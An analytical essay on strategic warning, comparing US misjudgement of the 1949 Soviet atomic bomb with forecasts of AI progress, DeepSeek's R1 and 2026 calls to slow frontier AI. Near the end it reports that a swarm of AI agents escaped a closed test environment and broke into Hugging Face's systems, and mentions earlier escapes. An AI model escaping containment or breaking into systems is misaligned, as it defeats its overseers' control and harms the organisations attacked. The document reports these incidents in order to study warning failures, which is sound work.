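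The analysts did have indirect evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they estimated. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had another use for so much calcium of that purity, and shipping papers later showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the calcium implied two large reactors. They rejected the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium to run them, even though the calcium was evidence against that doubtful estimate.

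Analysts lacked other evidence too. The CIA was tracking Soviet heavy water production but did not know that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Analysts also believed that Soviet spies in the American bomb project had achieved nothing useful. Burr says that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the first test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, within the range analysts gave in 1946.

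Missing data on espionage can therefore explain why analysts did not expect the bomb before 1950, but not why they had settled on 1953. They had assumed that the Soviet project would follow the American timetable, although the Soviets, unlike the Americans, knew from the start that a bomb would work. That assumption was a failure of theory, and the treatment of the calcium was a failure of judgement.

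Some officials prepared for a Soviet atomic test without trusting the forecasts of when it would happen. When Lewis Strauss joined the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1947, the leaders of the wartime bomb project thought the Soviets were a decade from building a bomb. Naval intelligence said 1952 at the earliest. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) recounts that within a week Strauss was asking about ways to detect a test. By the spring of 1949 the Air Force had a basic detection network running.

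On 3 September one of the network's planes picked up radioactive dust between Japan and Alaska, setting off its 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, but so many false alarms were tolerable because checking each one took only some extra flights and laboratory work. A CIA paper issued on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

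### Is AI easier or harder to warn about?

| Feature | Earlier cases | AI | Effect on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Japan, Egypt and Hamas hid their plans | Companies advertise progress and sometimes inflate it | Mostly easier |
| Form | An attack or collapse within days | A measurable trend, with possible sudden harms | Easier for the trend only |
| Feedback | Years or decades between wars | New test scores every few weeks | Easier, except for the gravest risks |
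| Evidence | Mostly secret, though public in the pandemic | Public models, private research records | Mixed |
| Warners | Some had a stake, such as Churchill in 1941 | Many work for companies that sell AI | Harder |

AI companies want customers and investors to know what their systems can do, so outsiders seldom have to infer progress from indirect evidence such as shipments of calcium. But a company can make its progress look greater than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, describes several cases. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one model to a public ranking. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a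 result.

Scores can also rise because the test was in a model's training data. When an answer option was removed from MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 could supply it 57% of the time, which suggests that it had been trained on some of them. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated models' abilities by less than they underestimated their MMLU scores. A government that developed AI in secret would be harder to judge than a company, and analysts would be in the position they were in before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

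AI forecasters have measurable trends to work from, a large advantage over Israeli officers in 1973, who had no such trend for the outbreak of war. But it is unclear which trend matters. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Present systems are better in some fields than others, and one that beat people in 80% of fields might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields remained. Forecasters also can't predict the date of a sudden accident or attack from a steady trend in abilities.

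People who forecast AI test scores get frequent feedback and can learn from their mistakes within months, but this feedback does not show whether they can forecast AGI or a catastrophe.

The most important evidence may be private. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, progress could speed up sharply, and AI companies hold the records that would show this. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signs will do much worse than people who can see the records. Companies have reasons to keep these records private, since rivals could use them and regulators might respond. An outside forecaster could then be like the FBI agents in 2001 who did not know what other offices had in their files.

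### DeepSeek and the kinds of technological surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at mathematics and programming. In their May 2026 Hoover Institution framework, Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their main example of a strategic technological surprise, which they define as a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns the assumptions behind plans, alters a strategic field and requires a major response. They classify surprises by the stage at which each occurs. The last column of the table applies their categories to DeepSeek.

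| What surprises people | Hoover's example | DeepSeek's R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its emergence | Prions, infectious agents without genes | No, similar models existed |
| Its timing | The Soviet bomb | Yes, for American policymakers |
| Its use | Hobby drones as weapons in Ukraine | Partly, an old software method under new limits |
| Its spread | Facebook becoming a main source of news | Possibly, since anyone could download it |
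| Its later effects | Asbestos causing cancer | Too early to say |

Langan Riekhof and Lin say that DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, because Chinese papers, patents and business activity had shown steady progress. Policymakers seldom talked to the people who followed that work. They also assumed that China needed the most advanced chips, which the United States had stopped it from buying. DeepSeek's engineers fitted their software closely to the chips they had. Programmers had known this method for decades but used it less as computing power became cheap.

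This resembles the error over Soviet uranium. In both cases Americans restricted a rival's access to the best inputs and assumed that it could not manage with poorer ones, because they had never needed to. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the DeepSeek case a failure of imagination, but if researchers had already drawn the right conclusion, policymakers didn't have to imagine anything. They had a wrong theory and did not consult the people who could have corrected it. (Forecasts that those researchers wrote before the release would be better evidence of this than what they said afterwards.)

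The framework is useful because different kinds of surprise call for different specialists. An engineer may predict when a model will pass a test but have little idea how criminals will use it or how quickly firms will buy it. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that unplanned uses and long-term effects may now be a greater danger than failing to predict the technology. Their view fits the record of AI forecasters, who have both overestimated and underestimated AI's economic effects.

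They define a surprise as strategic only if it warrants a major response, and they accept that this leaves the label partly up to policymakers. A government could then make its record look better by deciding that nothing important had happened. As a partial remedy, they propose that reviews examine why leaders had no plan as well as why analysts gave no warning.

### Planning on forecasts that nobody can score

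Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive from surveys, prediction markets, and models based on computing power. All had moved towards earlier dates over about five years. The reviewers treat this shift as a meaningful signal but give specific dates little weight, because AGI has not arrived and nobody can score the forecasts. A study of 95 older predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed.

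The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read one another's work. The reviewers also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If three methods all respond to the same impressive model, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the industry, and companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. A prediction of rapid AI progress may attract money and talent that speed it up, or persuade a government to slow it down. If AGI arrives early, it will be hard to judge how well the optimists foresaw it, because their forecasts may have helped to cause it.

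RAND's reviewers therefore advise governments to use forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and could prepare for early AGI in the same way. The reviewers also want governments to choose observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

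Two officials could disagree about whether AI had met the second trigger, depending on how they defined it. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code is only part of research. The reviewers warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because officials cannot foresee the circumstances. They also point out that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. That history could equally support firmer commitments, since a trigger that only starts a discussion could achieve as little as the pandemic exercises did. Governments could at least decide in advance who must reassess the plan and how soon.

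The report states that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the text, while people directed, checked and revised it. Readers can judge the arguments, but the three companies that made the models have a large stake in the subject. The text is also uneven. One chapter reports that a model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, while the next says that leading models remain well below expert level on it.

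Parts of the report were soon out of date. It said that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, but in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers had warned that yearly assessments might be too slow.

### The case for ignoring the dates

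Critics of AGI forecasting doubt that AGI is a single event. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap makes sense, because firms need time to adopt machines and people may prefer human workers, but the gap is so large that respondents may not have had a clear picture of either event. Different wording can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

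Even with a reliable date for AGI, a government would still have to work out what to do. Knowing that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 does not establish whether a new law would make it safer. Regulating too early could impose compliance costs that favour large companies, or discourage useful research. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent, so officials may underestimate this harm. Almost any precaution can also seem justified if the imagined catastrophe is bad enough.

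Strauss's detection network suggests how to prepare without relying on a date, since it would have been worth having whether the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949 or 1955. In The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a former intelligence officer similarly distinguishes warnings, which are usually about vulnerabilities and possibilities, from forecasts of likelihoods, which are much harder to judge. Like the network, skilled government evaluators of AI would be useful under many forecasts.

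This approach has limits, because some precautions are worthwhile only if the danger is close. A government that expected AGI in 2060 could let schools and labour markets adjust gradually, but it would not have time for that if it expected AGI in 2029. The threshold rule for acting still requires a rough probability, even if no one can show that the available estimates are accurate.

### The warnings of 2026

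Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI better than people at almost everything could be two years away. Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a "positioning statement" for his company. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions.

In September he went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the three steps proposed in his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would extend the agreement to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI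 agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Some staff were blunter. Days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

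The governments that would have to enforce a slowdown were unreceptive. President Donald Trump rejected it within days because he feared losing ground to China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The proposal included strict limits on AI chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which gave that charge some support.

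Trump's objection was more about the disadvantages of slowing down than the danger of carrying on. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still refuse to slow down alone if he thought China would take the lead. Better evidence of the danger would not persuade him without a way to verify that China had slowed down too. Research on persuasive warnings suggests a further obstacle, since both governments would have to give up a policy they were committed to.

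Other critics question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent says the call to slow frontier AI development "functions like a moat" because it would protect the companies already ahead. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the call may be an attempt to head off government regulation.

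A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it gains from being believed, but it is still evidence. Suppose the head of an AI company would be 80% likely to warn of a danger if it were real, and 40% likely to do so if it were not, because the warning also helps his business. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who had put the probability of the danger at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Altman's agreement adds less than a second independent warning would, because he has much the same interests. Coxon's statement is harder to explain as salesmanship because he was leaving, although former employees may still own shares.

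The commercial interest matters more in deciding who should control the pace. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection would hold even if the warning were entirely true. Homeland Security News Wire notes that biologists restrained their own work on DNA after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but argues that commercial rivals rarely do the same. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

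Outside evaluators could help with both problems if the companies did not choose them, because they could check the warnings as well as the companies' conduct. They would also make it easier to assess claims such as Amodei's that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave a time frame but said only that this "could" happen, so a year without such an event would not prove him wrong.

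### Were there earlier signs?

The September warnings were persuasive largely because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened before, including at Anthropic, so some companies had already seen agents behave in unintended ways, but that alone doesn't show that they missed a warning. Developers expect faults in testing, and investigators who looked only for faults resembling the break-in would overlook the many that led to nothing.

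An inquiry would establish when each company learned of an escape, whom it told, and what it changed before July. If a company kept an incident to itself, its rivals lacked the data to see the risk. If its engineers reported the incident but its managers did not fix the weakness, the company failed to respond to a warning it had.
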